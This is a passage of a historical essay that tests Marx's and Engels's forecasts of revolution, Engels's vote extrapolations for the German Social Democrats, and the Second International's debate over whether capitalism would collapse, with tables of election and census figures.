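Wada has a point about the drafts. Marx writes in them that the commune needs Western machines and a Russian revolution, but he does not say that Western workers must win first. He took it for granted, though, that they soon would. He wrote that capitalism in Europe and America was in a "fatal crisis" that would end only when capitalism was abolished. His new forecast for Russia therefore depended on his earlier forecast for the West. Marx had changed his mind about which countries would go first and whether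 a country had to industrialise under capitalism, but he still expected the industrial countries to follow soon.

After Marx's death, Engels stressed the condition about the West. D'Elia, a historian of socialism, quotes Shanin's comment that for Engels the commune's future was "inevitably subject" to a workers' revolution there. In *Marx, Chernyshevsky, and Economic Stages in Russia*, an afterword of 1894, Engels wrote that only the industrial workers of the West could initiate the commune's transformation, and that in hundreds of years no peasant commune had developed anything out of itself except its own disintegration. He attributed Marx's hopes of 1877 to the strength of the Russian terrorists at the time, when the tsar's fall had seemed imminent. "The Russian revolution did not come", he wrote, and railways, debt and taxes had been breaking up the commune ever since. He still thought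 the tsar's fall would give the Western labour movement new impetus.

Few socialists could have known about Marx's second thoughts. His 1877 letter appeared in an émigré journal in Geneva in 1886, and his drafts to Zasulich were first published in 1924, according to the *Marx-Zasulich Correspondence*. The parties of the Second International used the forecast of 1847 and 1867.

### Where the revolutions came

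The table compares the four countries Engels named with the main countries where a communist movement took power largely by its own efforts and kept it for decades. It leaves out countries such as Poland and East Germany, where the Soviet army put communists in power. The shares are approximate, and most are of the workforce, but the Russian figure is the share of people who lived from farming.

| Country | Revolution | Share in agriculture |
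|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1917 | 75% (1897) |
| Albania | 1944 | over 80% |
| Yugoslavia | 1945 | 70% (late 1940s) |
| Vietnam | 1945 in the north, 1975 in the south | over 80% |
| China | 1949 | 84% (1952) |
| Cuba | 1959 | 40% (1953) |
| Britain | None | 9% (1911) |
| United States | None | 31% (1910) |
| Germany | 1918–19; the monarchy fell, but private ownership survived | 35% (1907) |
| France | Paris Commune of 1871, which lasted about two months | 41% (1911) |

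The 1847 forecast was wrong about both place and timing. Five of the six lasting revolutions happened in countries where most people farmed. In China, a largely peasant army won a civil war when only a few million of the country's more than 500 million people worked in modern industry. Cuba was about as agricultural in the 1950s as France had been before 1914, so a large peasantry does not fully explain where the revolutions happened. In Russia, a losing war brought down the government. The Chinese, Yugoslav, Albanian and Vietnamese communists all gained strength by fighting a foreign occupier.

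Czechoslovakia comes closer to the forecast than the six. It had large engineering and armaments works, the communists won 38 per cent of the vote in 1946, and they took full power in February 1948, when no Soviet troops were in the country. But the Soviet army had driven out the Germans in 1945, the communists had run the police since then, and few people doubted that Stalin would back them. In 1968 it took a Soviet-led invasion to stop them from changing course.

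Marx's 1877 forecast for Russia was more accurate. He expected playing at constitutionalism followed by something more serious, which fairly describes the years from 1905 to 1917. The tsar conceded an elected parliament after Japan defeated Russia in 1905, and the monarchy fell in 1917 during another losing war. Marx was right about the place but expected the revolution about forty years too early.

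Nobody can test the 1882 forecast about the Russian commune, because it depended on a revolution in the West that did not succeed. The commune lasted longer than Engels expected. Peasants used it to divide up the landlords' estates in 1917 and 1918, and it held most peasant land until Stalin's government began forcing villages into collective farms in 1929.

Some Marxists reply that these revolutions do not count against the theory, because they did not produce socialism. Britain's Socialist Party argues in its introduction to the text, *The Communist Manifesto by Marx and Engels*, that Russia was too backward for genuine socialism to grow there. The shortages and police state that followed resemble what Marx and Engels predicted in *The German Ideology* for a revolution without abundance. But this defence replaces a forecast about where workers will take power with a claim about where they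 can succeed afterwards. The claim that they can succeed in rich countries remains untested, because no rich country has tried.

### Germany, 1918 and 1919

Germany came closest to fulfilling the forecast. It was the leading industrial power in Europe, with a large and well-organised working class. At the end of October 1918, with the war lost, sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle. Within days workers and soldiers had elected councils in most large cities, and on 9 November the Kaiser fell and the SPD leader Friedrich Ebert took over the government. The Austrian monarchy collapsed in the same weeks. The revolutions had come in the order Marx gave Guesde in 1879, first in Russia, then in Austria and Germany.

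The councils did not abolish private ownership. On 15 November the large employers recognised the trade unions and accepted an eight-hour day. In December a national congress of the councils voted 344 to 98 against making them the basis of the new state, and chose to hold parliamentary elections. Part of the Berlin working class revolted in January 1919. Ebert's government put down the revolt with troops and right-wing volunteers, who murdered Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht, the leaders of the new Communist Party. The two socialist parties together then won about 45 per cent of the vote, which was not enough to govern alone. In the spring the army and the volunteers also crushed a short-lived council republic in Munich.

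Communists have blamed the defeat on the SPD's leaders. This reasonably explains January, when the government chose to use force, but not the December vote, when delegates elected by workers and soldiers gave up the chance to keep power. Most delegates wanted peace, a republic and shorter hours, and by then they had all three or could expect them soon. Germany met Engels's conditions better than any other country that had a revolution, and its workers did overthrow a government. The forecast was partly right about the uprising there, but wrong about what the workers would do next.

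### The repairs

Marxists have offered several explanations for why the first lasting revolution came in Russia. Those given before 1917 deserve more credit than those devised afterward to fit the event.

Lenin is associated with the idea that capitalism is a worldwide chain that breaks at its weakest link. In August 1915 he wrote that capitalism develops unevenly and that socialism could therefore win first in a few countries or even in one, but he did not say which. In January 1917 he told young socialists in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar fell about seven weeks later. That spring Lenin still described Russia as one of the most backward countries in Europe, where socialism could not win at once, and he hoped its revolution would set off others. The finished theory, with Russia as the weakest link, dates from after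 1917, and Stalin gave it textbook form in 1924. The theory also cannot be used to identify the weakest link before it breaks. In 1914 Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire looked at least as fragile as Russia.

Trotsky has a better claim to foresight. In *Results and Prospects* (1906), which he wrote in prison after the failed revolution of 1905, he argued that workers could come to power in a backward country sooner than in an advanced one. The Russian state and foreign investors had built modern factories in a peasant country, so Russia had a concentrated working class but a weak class of native owners, who were too afraid of the workers to lead a revolution against the tsar. He thought that once in power, the workers would have to go beyond democratic reforms. He named this theory uneven and combined development only in his *History of the Russian Revolution* (1930), where he noted that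 in 1914 firms with more than a thousand workers employed 41 per cent of industrial workers in Russia and under 18 per cent in the United States.

Trotsky correctly predicted, eleven years in advance, who would take power in Russia and why. He also said that Russian workers could not keep power without help from victorious workers in Europe, but the Soviet state lasted until 1991 without that help. His supporters answer that the workers themselves had lost power to officials by the 1920s. His theory fits China badly because it gives urban workers the leading role, while the Chinese communists won from the countryside.

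Antonio Gramsci, a young Italian socialist journalist, accepted that the forecast had failed. In "The Revolution against *Capital*", an article of December 1917, he wrote that the Bolsheviks had made their revolution against Marx's book. *Capital* had been the book of the owners more than of the workers in Russia, he said, because it seemed to prove that the country must first have a long period of capitalism. He thought that three years of war had united the people in a way that normally took decades of class struggle, and that Marx could not have foreseen such a war. Gramsci was writing seven weeks after the revolution, so this was not a prediction, but he described the forecast's failure accurately. In prison in the 1930s he offered an explanation for why the West had been different. He wrote that the state had been everything in Russia, while in the West schools, churches, newspapers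 and parties also supported the existing order and remained strong when the state was in trouble.

### Why the industrial countries had no such revolution

The most common explanation is that workers there had other ways to improve their lives. By 1914 most men in Britain, France, Germany and the United States could vote in national elections. Marx said in an 1872 speech in Amsterdam that workers in England and America, and perhaps in Holland, might reach their goal by peaceful means, so the lack of an armed uprising in Britain does not by itself refute him. But voters did not end capitalism either. The furthest the British went was after 1945, when a Labour government bought out the coal mines, the railways and other industries that together made up about a fifth of the economy.

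Trade unions and social insurance also made workers less likely to overthrow capitalism, as German employers understood when they conceded the eight-hour day during a revolution. Marx's remark about the British Empire is one of the few explanations anyone offered in advance, but it does not explain why German workers, whose country had a small and unprofitable empire, also stopped short of overthrowing capitalism, or why workers in the United States never came close.

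In *Capitalism and Social Democracy* (1985), the political scientist Adam Przeworski questioned whether workers were ever numerous enough to win elections on their own. He counted manual workers in industry, mining, building and transport, together with their families, as a share of the electorate in several European countries. In Germany the share peaked at about 37 per cent in 1903. It passed half only in Belgium, where it reached 50.1 per cent in 1912 and then fell. Socialist parties that wanted to win elections therefore had to attract clerks, farmers and shopkeepers. They did this by speaking less about workers as a class, which gave some workers less reason to vote for them.

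Marx might have answered that clerks also live by selling their labour, and on that wider definition wage earners did become a large majority. Przeworski's count shows that they did not act as a single class. But it does not explain why capitalism survived in Britain, where Engels expected the revolution to go fastest and where about three-quarters of working people were in manual jobs in 1911.

Another of Przeworski's arguments fits Britain better. Even workers who believe that socialism would make them richer would first have to live through a transition in which owners withdraw their money and factories close. Suppose a worker earns 100 a year under capitalism, and would earn 60 a year during ten years of upheaval and 150 a year afterward. He loses 400 in the first ten years and needs eight more years to make up the loss. If his wage under capitalism would have risen in the meantime, he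 has to wait longer. A Russian soldier in 1917 faced a different choice, because he was already living through an upheaval and might not survive it.

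## Engels's forecast of power for the German Social Democrats

Long before the revolution of 1918, Engels expected the German Social Democrats to come to power through steady growth, and he thought he could estimate when. His evidence was the party's vote in elections to the Reichstag, the national parliament. Men could vote in these elections from the age of 25. Unlike his and Marx's other dated forecasts, which were based on a theory or a historical parallel, this one was based on a measured trend, as many current forecasts about AI are. A reader can therefore check the arithmetic as well as the outcome.

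### What Engels forecast, 1890 to 1895

From 1878 the Anti-Socialist Law banned the party's organisations, meetings and newspapers, but its candidates could still stand for the Reichstag. In the election of 20 February 1890 the party nearly doubled its vote. Six days later Engels wrote to Marx's daughter Laura Lafargue that the German revolution had started on election day and that the decisive crisis might be a few years off. He feared that Chancellor Otto von Bismarck and the young Emperor would provoke a fight before the party was ready. The letter is in GHDI, an online collection of documents on German history.

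In the *Newcastle Daily Chronicle* of 3 March, Engels wrote that the election marked "the beginning of the end of the Bismarck period". Bismarck resigned about two weeks later. Engels had expected him to dissolve the new Reichstag first, but it was still a good forecast. The Anti-Socialist Law lapsed that autumn.

In October 1891 Engels wrote in *Socialism in Germany*, an article for a French workers' almanac, that one could now determine the date of the Social Democrats' victory "almost by mathematical calculation". He expected them to win at least 2.5 million votes at the next election, due in 1895, and 3.5 to 4 million by 1900, out of ten million registered voters. The other large parties had 1.2 to 1.4 million votes each, and he thought a united party with 2.5 million could force any government to capitulate. He predicted that the party would win in about ten years if peace lasted, and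 that a war would bring either victory in two or three years or ruin for fifteen to twenty years.

*Engels to August Bebel*, written the same month, summarised the article for the party's leader and spoke of "the almost absolute certainty of coming to power within ten years", again on condition of peace. According to press reports, Bebel had said that Engels prophesied the collapse of bourgeois society in 1898. Engels replied that he had said only that the party might possibly come to power by then. He would be very cautious about dating a collapse, because a rotten old society could survive for a few decades if nothing from outside disturbed it. But he called the party's arrival at the possibility of power "a pure calculation of probability according to mathematical laws".

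The next election came two years early because the government dissolved the Reichstag after it rejected a bill to enlarge the army. The party gained again, and a London newspaper asked Engels whether he expected a socialist government soon. In the *Interview of Frederick Engels by the Daily Chronicle Correspondent* (July 1893), he replied that at its normal rate of growth the party would have a majority between 1900 and 1910. In his introduction of March 1895, which also contains his admission about 1848, Engels forecast that by the end of the century the party would win over most small business owners and small peasants and become "the decisive power in the land".

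Engels predicted different outcomes as well as different dates. He called power possible by 1898 and almost certain by 1901, and later gave dates for a majority and for a "decisive" position. He never explained how one outcome would lead to the next.

### The vote series

The table gives the votes Engels cited in 1895. The vote shares come from GHDI's *Election Results in Overview*, which reproduces the official statistics.

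| Election | Socialist votes | Share of votes | Average growth per year since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 102,000 | 3.2% | – |
| 1874 | 352,000 | 6.8% | 51% |
| 1877 | 493,000 | 9.1% | 12% |
| 1881 | 312,000 | 6.1% | −11% |
| 1884 | 550,000 | 9.7% | 21% |
| 1887 | 763,000 | 10.1% | 12% |
| 1890 | 1,427,000 | 19.7% | 23% |
| 1893 | 1,787,000 | 23.3% | 8% |

Engels copied the vote totals accurately. The only large discrepancy is for 1871, because statisticians later corrected that total to 124,000. But his series omits the 1878 election, when the vote fell to 437,000, and the version in his 1891 article also omits 1881, so its French readers saw no fall in the vote.

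Engels also tended to round in the party's favour. In July 1893, before the final returns were in, he put the party's vote at over two million, when it was under 1.8 million. In 1895 he gave the correct total but called it "over a quarter of the votes cast", when it was 23.3 per cent.

### The extrapolation

Between 1884 and 1893 the socialist vote grew by about 14 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 3.4 million in 1898. The next table compares this projection with the results in GHDI's *Elections to the Reichstag (1890–1912)*.

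| Election | Votes at 14% growth | Actual votes | Share of votes | Seats (of 397) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 3.4 million | 2.1 million | 27.2% | 56 |
| 1903 | 6.6 million | 3.0 million | 31.7% | 81 |
| 1907 | 11.2 million | 3.3 million | 29.0% | 43 |
| 1912 | 21.5 million | 4.25 million | 34.8% | 110 |

The projection was 1.3 million votes too high at the first election. By 1907 it would have given the socialists practically every vote cast, and by 1912 it was well above the 14.4 million Germans eligible to vote. The socialist vote could not exceed the size of the electorate, so its growth rate had to fall eventually.

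Using the party's share of the vote avoids part of this problem, but the projected date then depends on how the share is assumed to grow. It rose from 9.7 to 23.3 per cent between 1884 and 1893. It would have passed half in about 1901 if it had kept growing by the same percentage each year, or in about 1911 if it had kept gaining the same number of points. Engels's range of 1900 to 1910 is therefore a fair reading of the data he had, though he didn't publish his method, so nobody can tell whether he reached it this way.

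His targets of 1891 also assumed growth well below the party's recent pace. To get from 1.4 million votes in 1890 to between 3.5 and 4 million in 1900, its vote had to grow by 9 to 11 per cent a year. It actually grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1890 to 1903, and did not pass 3.5 million until 1912. By then there were over four million more registered voters than in 1890, and 29 per cent of registered voters voted socialist. Engels had expected 35 to 40 per cent by 1900.

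Between 1890 and 1893, the Social Democrats' vote grew at its slowest rate since it recovered from its drop in 1881. Engels nevertheless wrote in 1895 that the party could "count even today on two and a quarter million voters". Three years later it polled 2.1 million.

The party had grown fastest among Protestant workers in the industrial towns. Its growth slowed because many Catholic workers voted for the Centre, the Catholic party, and most Polish workers voted for Polish candidates. By Przeworski's count, manual workers and their families were at most about 37 per cent of the electorate, so a majority also required many votes from other classes.

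Engels was counting on small business owners and peasants for those votes, but too few came over. In *The Peasant Question in France and Germany* (1894), he argued that the party must become a power in the countryside, but he opposed promising small peasants that it would preserve their holdings, since he thought large-scale farming was bound to ruin them. This gave peasants little reason to vote socialist. The party's congress took the same position in October 1895, two months after his death, when it rejected a programme of help for small farmers. Most small farms also survived, so ruin did not drive their owners to the socialists either.

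### From votes to power

A larger vote would not by itself have put the socialists in office, because the Emperor appointed the chancellor, who did not need the Reichstag's confidence. The Reichstag could reject laws and budgets, but the Emperor and the governments of the German states could dissolve it. In December 1913, after army officers had illegally locked up civilians in the Alsatian town of Zabern, the Reichstag passed a vote of no confidence in Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg by 293 to 54, but he stayed in office.

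Engels had suggested a way round this when he wrote that 2.5 million votes would force any government to capitulate. The party passed that number in 1903, with over a million more votes than any rival, but the government did not capitulate. Although the other parties were divided, as Engels had said, they all opposed the socialists.

The electoral system also worked against the party. The government had meant each constituency to have about 100,000 inhabitants, but it did not redraw the boundaries as people moved to the cities. Engels told the *Daily Chronicle* that Wilhelm Liebknecht, a founder of the party, had won 51,000 votes in a Berlin constituency of some 500,000 people. If no candidate won more than half of the votes, the top two went to a second ballot, where voters from all the other parties usually united against the socialists. The socialists won only 20 of their 85 second ballots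 in 1893. In 1907 they won one seat for about every 76,000 votes, while the Centre Party won one for about every 21,000.

This was unfair, but it didn't cost the party a majority. If seats had matched votes in 1912, its best year, it would have had about 138 seats instead of 110, still short of the 199 needed for a majority. The slower growth of the vote is therefore enough to explain why the party never won the majority Engels forecast.

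Engels knew that the Reichstag was weak. The historian Callesen, in *Engels on Revolutionary Tactics, 1889-1895*, points out that Engels did not think 51 per cent of the vote would automatically bring power. He expected the votes to show how much support the party had, while its opponents weakened themselves by quarrelling with each other. The government would still have an army, but he expected the army to become socialist too.

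In a letter of December 1884, *Engels to Paul Lafargue*, Engels argued that a German revolution was bound to begin in the army. In his 1891 article, he wrote that one soldier in five was a socialist, that it would be one in three within a few years, and that the army would have a socialist majority by 1900. Germans became soldiers at twenty but could not vote until twenty-five, and most of the party's recruits were young, so he expected the army to turn socialist before the electorate did.

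Engels seems to have taken the figure of "one in five" from the party's share of the vote in 1890 and applied it to the army, since nobody had surveyed the soldiers. It was probably too high, because the army recruited disproportionately from the countryside, where the party was weakest. According to Callesen, it was clear by 1893 that the party's rural vote was improving more slowly than Engels had expected. Even soldiers who sympathised with the socialists might have obeyed an order to fire on a crowd. The army remained obedient until the autumn of 1918, when it had been at war for four years and faced certain defeat.

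Engels made his forecast conditional on peace, and Germany fought no war with another European power until August 1914, after every deadline he set had passed. He also warned that the government might turn to violence or discard the constitution, which could delay victory by a few years. It did neither. A bill against "subversion", which Engels mocked in his 1895 introduction, failed in the Reichstag that May. The forecast therefore had a fair test. Engels correctly predicted that the socialist vote would keep growing, and it rose at every election from 1884 to 1912. But this growth did not bring the party to power as he expected, and every date he gave was wrong.

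### Office after defeat, 1918 and 1919

The Social Democrats did eventually come to power. Two of them joined the government in October 1918, after the generals had admitted that the war was lost, and Ebert became its head on 9 November. A defender of Engels could say he was right that the party would come to power and wrong only about the date.

However, the party did not take office in the way Engels had forecast. His calculation was for a party that grew in peacetime until no government could resist it. Defeat in war brought down the old government in 1918, when the party's last election result was almost seven years old. Engels had discussed gaining power through war as a separate case, without calling it certain or even likely. He wrote to Bebel that he hoped for peace because a war would force the party to risk everything.

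Engels's forecast of what would happen in a war was only loosely accurate. He expected the party either to win within two or three years or to be ruined for fifteen to twenty. The First World War lasted more than four years, and the party did not take Germany into socialism and was not ruined until 1933. He also expected socialists to fight Russia by revolutionary methods and, if necessary, to replace the German government during the war. In August 1914 the party's deputies voted for the government's war loans, and most of them went on supporting the war.

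Engels used "power" to mean that socialists would take over the means of production. In the letter to Bebel, he wrote that the party would need masses of people with technical training to do this, and he thought it could recruit enough young engineers, doctors, lawyers and teachers in eight to ten years. If a war brought the party to power earlier, he expected the technicians to betray it wherever they could and to cheat it even if it used terror against them. He recalled that the French revolutionaries had left the lower offices of state to old reactionaries, who obstructed everything.

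This warning was more accurate than the forecast. Ebert's government kept the old officials and officers in their posts because it had nobody to replace them with, and it used the officers against workers who wanted to take the revolution further. In March 1920, some of the volunteer troops who had fought on its side marched into Berlin and forced the government out of the city for several days. It had not socialised any major industry by then.

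The socialists also fell short of the majority Engels forecast in the elections of 1919 and 1920, after a revolution and with the obstacles of the old system gone. Women had the vote, the voting age was 20, seats were proportional to votes and the government depended on parliament. The two socialist parties together won about 45 per cent of the vote in January 1919. In June 1920 the Social Democrats' own vote fell from 11.5 million to 6.1 million, as many of their supporters moved to parties on the left and right, and all the socialist and communist parties together won about 42 per cent.

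### Forecast or encouragement

Some historians doubt that Engels meant his dates as firm predictions. Callesen describes the breakthrough at the end of the decade as hypothetical, possible in Germany only under certain preconditions. In his view, Engels valued elections mainly for spreading the party's ideas and measuring its strength, and rising votes gave workers confidence and frightened their opponents. Engels wrote in 1895 that the regular count of votes had become "our best means of propaganda". Callesen mentions that Victor Adler, the leader of the Austrian Social Democrats, asked Engels why he had named 1898 and never got an answer.

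D'Elia, by contrast, finds a real change in Engels's thinking in the early 1890s, when Engels became convinced that the German party could move straight to power without a period of rule by the liberal middle class. D'Elia thinks the election results did most to convince Engels. Kautsky also seems to have taken the predictions as sincere. He complained to Adler that Engels did not restrain his revolutionary imagination or his desire to predict the great apocalypse.

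Scholars also disagree about how Engels expected the party to gain power. *Marx and Engels's electoral strategy* challenges the claim in *Paper Stones* (1986), a history of socialist parties in elections by Przeworski and John Sprague, that Engels approved a peaceful, parliamentary road to socialism. Engels did leave open the possibility of a fight, in a passage about keeping the party's "shock force" intact "until the decisive day". Both *Die Neue Zeit*, the party's theoretical journal, and the 1895 edition cut that passage. The party did not gain power by the date he forecast, either through elections or by force.

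Engels's letter to Bebel is the best evidence that he believed his forecast. It was private, and Bebel, who was at least as confident as Engels, did not need encouragement. In it Engels denied having prophesied the collapse of bourgeois society in 1898 and said he would be very cautious about any such prophecy, but in the same paragraph he presented the party's chance of power as a matter of mathematics. If he had only wanted to raise spirits, he would have had no reason to treat the two differently. The generous rounding in his interview and his introduction suggests that he liked the effect of a large number, but he could have wanted to encourage his readers and still believed the forecast.

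## The collapse of capitalism expected by the Second International

Engels and most other leaders of the Second International expected slumps to become worse until the capitalist economy stopped working altogether. Socialists called this the collapse, and Bebel liked to call it the great *Kladderadatsch*, a comic German word for a crash. Engels told Bebel in 1891 that he would not put a date on it.

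Tudor and Tudor (1988), in *Marxism and Social Democracy*, a collection of translated articles and letters, explain why the expectation of collapse suited the German party. While the Anti-Socialist Law was in force, an uprising would have been suicidal, and the Reichstag was too weak to bring about fundamental change. Engels's answer was that capitalism would break down through its own defects, and that the party should meanwhile use elections to survive and gather strength. Members could obey the law and still think of themselves as revolutionaries, but only as long as they believed in the collapse.

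### Falling prices and the Erfurt Programme

Prices fell for more than twenty years after the crash of 1873. By 1896 British wholesale prices were about 40 per cent lower, and prices had fallen similarly in other industrial countries. Railways and steamships had brought cheap grain from America and Russia, and new methods had made steel and chemicals cheaper. Farmers and manufacturers complained of poor profits, and people at the time called the period the Great Depression. But output went on growing, and because food was cheap, British wages bought more than before.

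In his November 1886 preface to the English edition of Marx's *Capital*, Engels wrote that the ten-year cycle of boom and slump seemed to have run its course and had left England in "a permanent and chronic depression". He attributed this to productive power growing geometrically while markets grew at best arithmetically. If output doubles every period, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, while the market grows only from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, half of the goods in the fourth period find no buyer. He thought that the number of unemployed was rising every year and that one could "almost calculate the moment" when they would lose patience.

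The depression was not permanent. Unemployment among British trade unionists fell from about 10 per cent in 1886 to about 2 per cent in 1889. It rose in the early 1890s and then fell again, so the business cycle continued. Engels also gave no reason why markets should grow so slowly. People buy goods mostly with the incomes they earn by producing other goods, so output and markets tend to grow together.

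Five years later, the Social Democratic Party of Germany put a similar expectation into *The Erfurt Program* (1891). Kautsky drafted the theoretical part, and Bernstein wrote most of the list of demands. In the first part, the party declared that economic development would ruin small business "by a necessity of nature", as a more literal English translation puts it. The party also declared that crises were becoming more extensive and more devastating, that they made insecurity the normal state of society, and that they proved private ownership incompatible with the full development of production. The second part demanded reforms including an eight-hour day, votes for women and free medical care.

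The programme does not mention a collapse or give a date. Kautsky went further in his 1892 commentary, which became one of the most widely read Marxist books of the period. He wrote that economic forces were driving capitalist production irresistibly towards shipwreck, and that society would have to move on to socialism or fall back into barbarism.

### Bebel's great collapse

Many German workers learned of the expected collapse from Bebel, the party's best speaker. *Speeches of August Bebel* (Bebel, 1928) records him telling the Reichstag in July 1871 that he hoped his party could achieve all its demands before the end of the century. At the Erfurt congress in 1891 he said that all but a few people in the hall would live to see its final aims realised. *German Socialists*, a press cable in the Papers Past archive, reports that he also admitted at the congress that a popular rising had no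 chance of success at the time. He could believe both things because he expected the collapse, more than any rising, to achieve those aims.

Later he expected a war to set off the collapse. In January 1903 he told the Reichstag that the arms race would end in a great collision, followed by a great collapse. In November 1911, just after France and Germany settled a dispute over Morocco that had nearly led to war, he said that some government would one day decide it was better to fight now than to wait until it was weaker. Sixteen or eighteen million men would march against each other, and general bankruptcy, mass unemployment and famine would follow. He called the runs on savings banks that summer a small foretaste of this. He reminded the other deputies that they had laughed at this forecast before, and said the collapse had "only been postponed".

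Bebel insisted that his opponents, not the socialists, would bring about the catastrophe. In 1911 he predicted that governments would start a war that would ruin the economy, whereas the party's Erfurt Programme had predicted that ordinary business would produce worse and worse crises. Bebel's belief that capitalism caused wars connects the two forecasts, but a war can also ruin an economy that was working well.

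### Bernstein's attack

Bernstein had edited the party's newspaper in exile during the ban and had worked closely with Engels in London, where he still lived because the German police had a warrant for his arrest. In January 1897 he lectured on Marx's teaching to the Fabian Society, a group of English socialists who favoured gradual reform. He later told Bebel that he had realised during the lecture that he was not convincing even himself. He decided to separate what Marx got right from what he got wrong. He thought that he and others had stretched the theory so far that it could be used to support any conclusion, which made it worthless as proof.

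In London in 1896, the Second International passed a resolution, without discussion, warning that a crisis could be imminent and calling on workers to learn how to manage production. Bernstein began an article of January 1898, translated by Tudor and Tudor, with this resolution and described the theory behind it. An immensely severe trade crisis would cause so much misery that the masses would turn against capitalism. Their movement would become irresistible, the system would break down for good, and the workers would take power and reorganise society. Bernstein doubted that such a crisis was coming, or that workers could build socialism if it did.

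He took his figures from the Prussian business censuses of 1882 and 1895. The table gives the number of people working in industry by size of firm.

| Size of firm | Workers, 1882 | Workers, 1895 | Change | Share, 1882 | Share, 1895 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 755,176 | 674,042 | −11% | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| 1–5 employees | 1,031,141 | 1,078,396 | +5% | 30.4% | 23.7% |
| 6–50 employees | 641,594 | 1,070,427 | +67% | 18.9% | 23.5% |
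| Over 50 employees | 962,382 | 1,734,884 | +80% | 28.4% | 38.1% |

Bernstein accepted that large firms were growing fast, but he argued that they were mostly replacing the smallest businesses and that medium-sized firms were growing almost as quickly. In farming, medium-sized holdings had increased in number and area, and the number of large estates had hardly changed.

In *Evolutionary Socialism* (1899), Bernstein extended the case to other countries and explained why small firms survived. Bakers stayed in business because customers wanted bread from nearby, although factories could bake it more cheaply. Large firms sold cheap half-finished goods that small workshops could finish. New products such as the bicycle created new repair shops. He also reported that across Germany, firms with up to five people had increased their staff by 24 per cent while the population grew by 13.5 per cent.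 These figures overstate the growth of small industrial firms because they include shops. In Prussian industry alone, employment in firms of that size grew by much less than the population.

Bernstein also gave figures on income. The number of Prussian taxpayers with more than 3,000 marks a year rose from about 44,000 in 1854 to about 347,000 in 1897–98, a nearly eightfold increase, while the population doubled. He acknowledged that some of the increase was due to higher prices and to the provinces that Prussia annexed in 1866. The figures are still good evidence against Marx's picture of a shrinking number of magnates above a growing mass of poor people. Bernstein wrote in his preface to the book that the possessing classes had grown in number. But people at this income level were still only about one in a hundred Prussians, and a growing number of well-off people can own a growing share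 of the wealth.

Bernstein also expected crises in particular industries to replace general ones, unless some extraordinary event threw businesses in all countries into a panic and dried up credit everywhere. Engels had written in a note to the third volume of *Capital* that steamships, the telegraph and investment overseas had removed most of the old causes of crises, but he thought that cartels (agreements between firms to limit output or fix prices) and tariffs could cause far more violent ones. Bernstein saw no compelling reason to expect these. He argued that firms could adjust sooner because they had quicker news of their markets and easier credit, and that trouble in one industry need not spread to all because there were now more industries. A recent slump in textiles had left most other industries unharmed, although he admitted that orders for weapons and warships had helped the metal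 trades.

Bernstein also argued that a collapse would be a disaster for the party. A socialist government that took power during a slump would face hundreds of thousands of separate businesses. It could not abolish capitalism by decree, could not do without it, and could not give owners the security they needed to keep producing. Revolutionaries had been able to break up feudal estates and sell the pieces, but nobody could do this with a factory. He therefore wanted the party to organise workers, extend democracy and fight for reforms. He thought that a good factory law could contain more socialism than nationalising a whole group of factories. He wrote that the final goal of socialism "is nothing to me, the movement is everything".

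### The replies

The first long reply to Bernstein came from Parvus, the pen name of Alexander Helphand, a Russian-born journalist who had just taken over a socialist newspaper in Saxony. He published seventeen articles against Bernstein in two months. Parvus pointed out that one-man businesses and firms with up to five employees employed 52.7 per cent of Prussian industrial workers in 1882 and 38.4 per cent in 1895. Between the same years, the output of the average German blast furnace rose from 14,545 to 23,027 tonnes, while the number of furnaces fell from 261 to 216.

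He also showed that the size of a firm's workforce can be a poor guide to its power. Germany's great dye industry had only about twenty workers per company. The banks and stock exchanges had fewer than six people per business, so Bernstein's method classed them as small firms. The shipbuilding figures included a few hundred builders of barges and small boats, which obscured the yards that built ocean liners. Many shopkeepers were independent in name only, and the petroleum syndicate set its dealers' purchase prices, selling prices and profits.

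Parvus won the argument about how concentrated industry was, but this did not settle Bernstein's practical point that a government that wants to run the whole economy has to deal with every firm, however unimportant. Parvus replied that a shopkeeper who already depended on a capitalist supplier would hardly notice a change to a socialist one, and that laundresses and barbers would not stop a revolution. He conceded that the peasants were the greatest difficulty, and his only answer was that difficulty did not prove impossibility.

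In *Reform or Revolution*, Luxemburg called the collapse of capitalism the "corner-stone of scientific socialism". She argued that without it workers could not expropriate the owners, so Bernstein, having rejected the collapse, had to give up expropriation and settle for cooperatives and trade unions. In her account, justifying that required him to give up Marx's theory of history, then Marx's theory of surplus value, and finally the class struggle. She concluded that he had begun by dropping the goal while keeping the movement, and had ended by losing the movement too.

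This argument concerns what follows if capitalism will not collapse, and gives no reason to think that it will. Bernstein could accept all of it and reply that the party should face the consequences. Luxemburg offered evidence elsewhere in the book. She argued that credit makes crises worse, since it lets firms produce far more than they can sell and then disappears at the first sign of trouble. She also argued that cartels sharpen the struggle for markets, since they keep prices up at home by selling cheaply abroad. In the second edition, of 1908, she could add that general crises had broken out in 1900 and 1907. Bernstein's conjecture failed both times, though industry recovered from each crisis within a few years.

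Kautsky took months to reply to his old friend Bernstein. In October 1898 he granted that democracy was making violent catastrophes less likely in England, but not in America or on the Continent, where he saw them "everywhere in the making". He complained that Bernstein had undermined the party's tactics without proposing new ones.

Adler, the Austrian leader, defended Marx but kept little of the forecast. He thought Marx had shown the direction of development but could not say when or how it would reach its end, and that Marx and Engels had often been wrong when they tried. He thought the dispute made no practical difference, since both sides worked for reforms every day. He also doubted that workers would mind learning that they need not go through growing misery first. Tudor and Tudor describe other leading Social Democrats who had lost confidence as capitalism survived one crisis after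 another. The party repudiated Bernstein's views at its congresses but never expelled him, and it kept campaigning for the reforms he recommended.

### Luxemburg's missing buyers

Neither side of the 1898 debate had proved that capitalism must collapse or that it need not. Luxemburg tried to prove that it must in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). She asked who buys the goods that capitalists do not consume themselves but want to turn into new capital.

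Suppose firms produce goods worth 100 a year. They buy 60 from each other to replace worn-out machines and used-up materials, and workers buy 20 with their wages. The remaining 20 is surplus value, of which the owners consume 10 and want to invest 10. Luxemburg asked who buys the last 10. Workers have already spent their wages, and if the owners consumed the goods themselves, they would not be investing. She concluded that the buyers must be people outside capitalism, such as peasants, artisans and the inhabitants of colonies.

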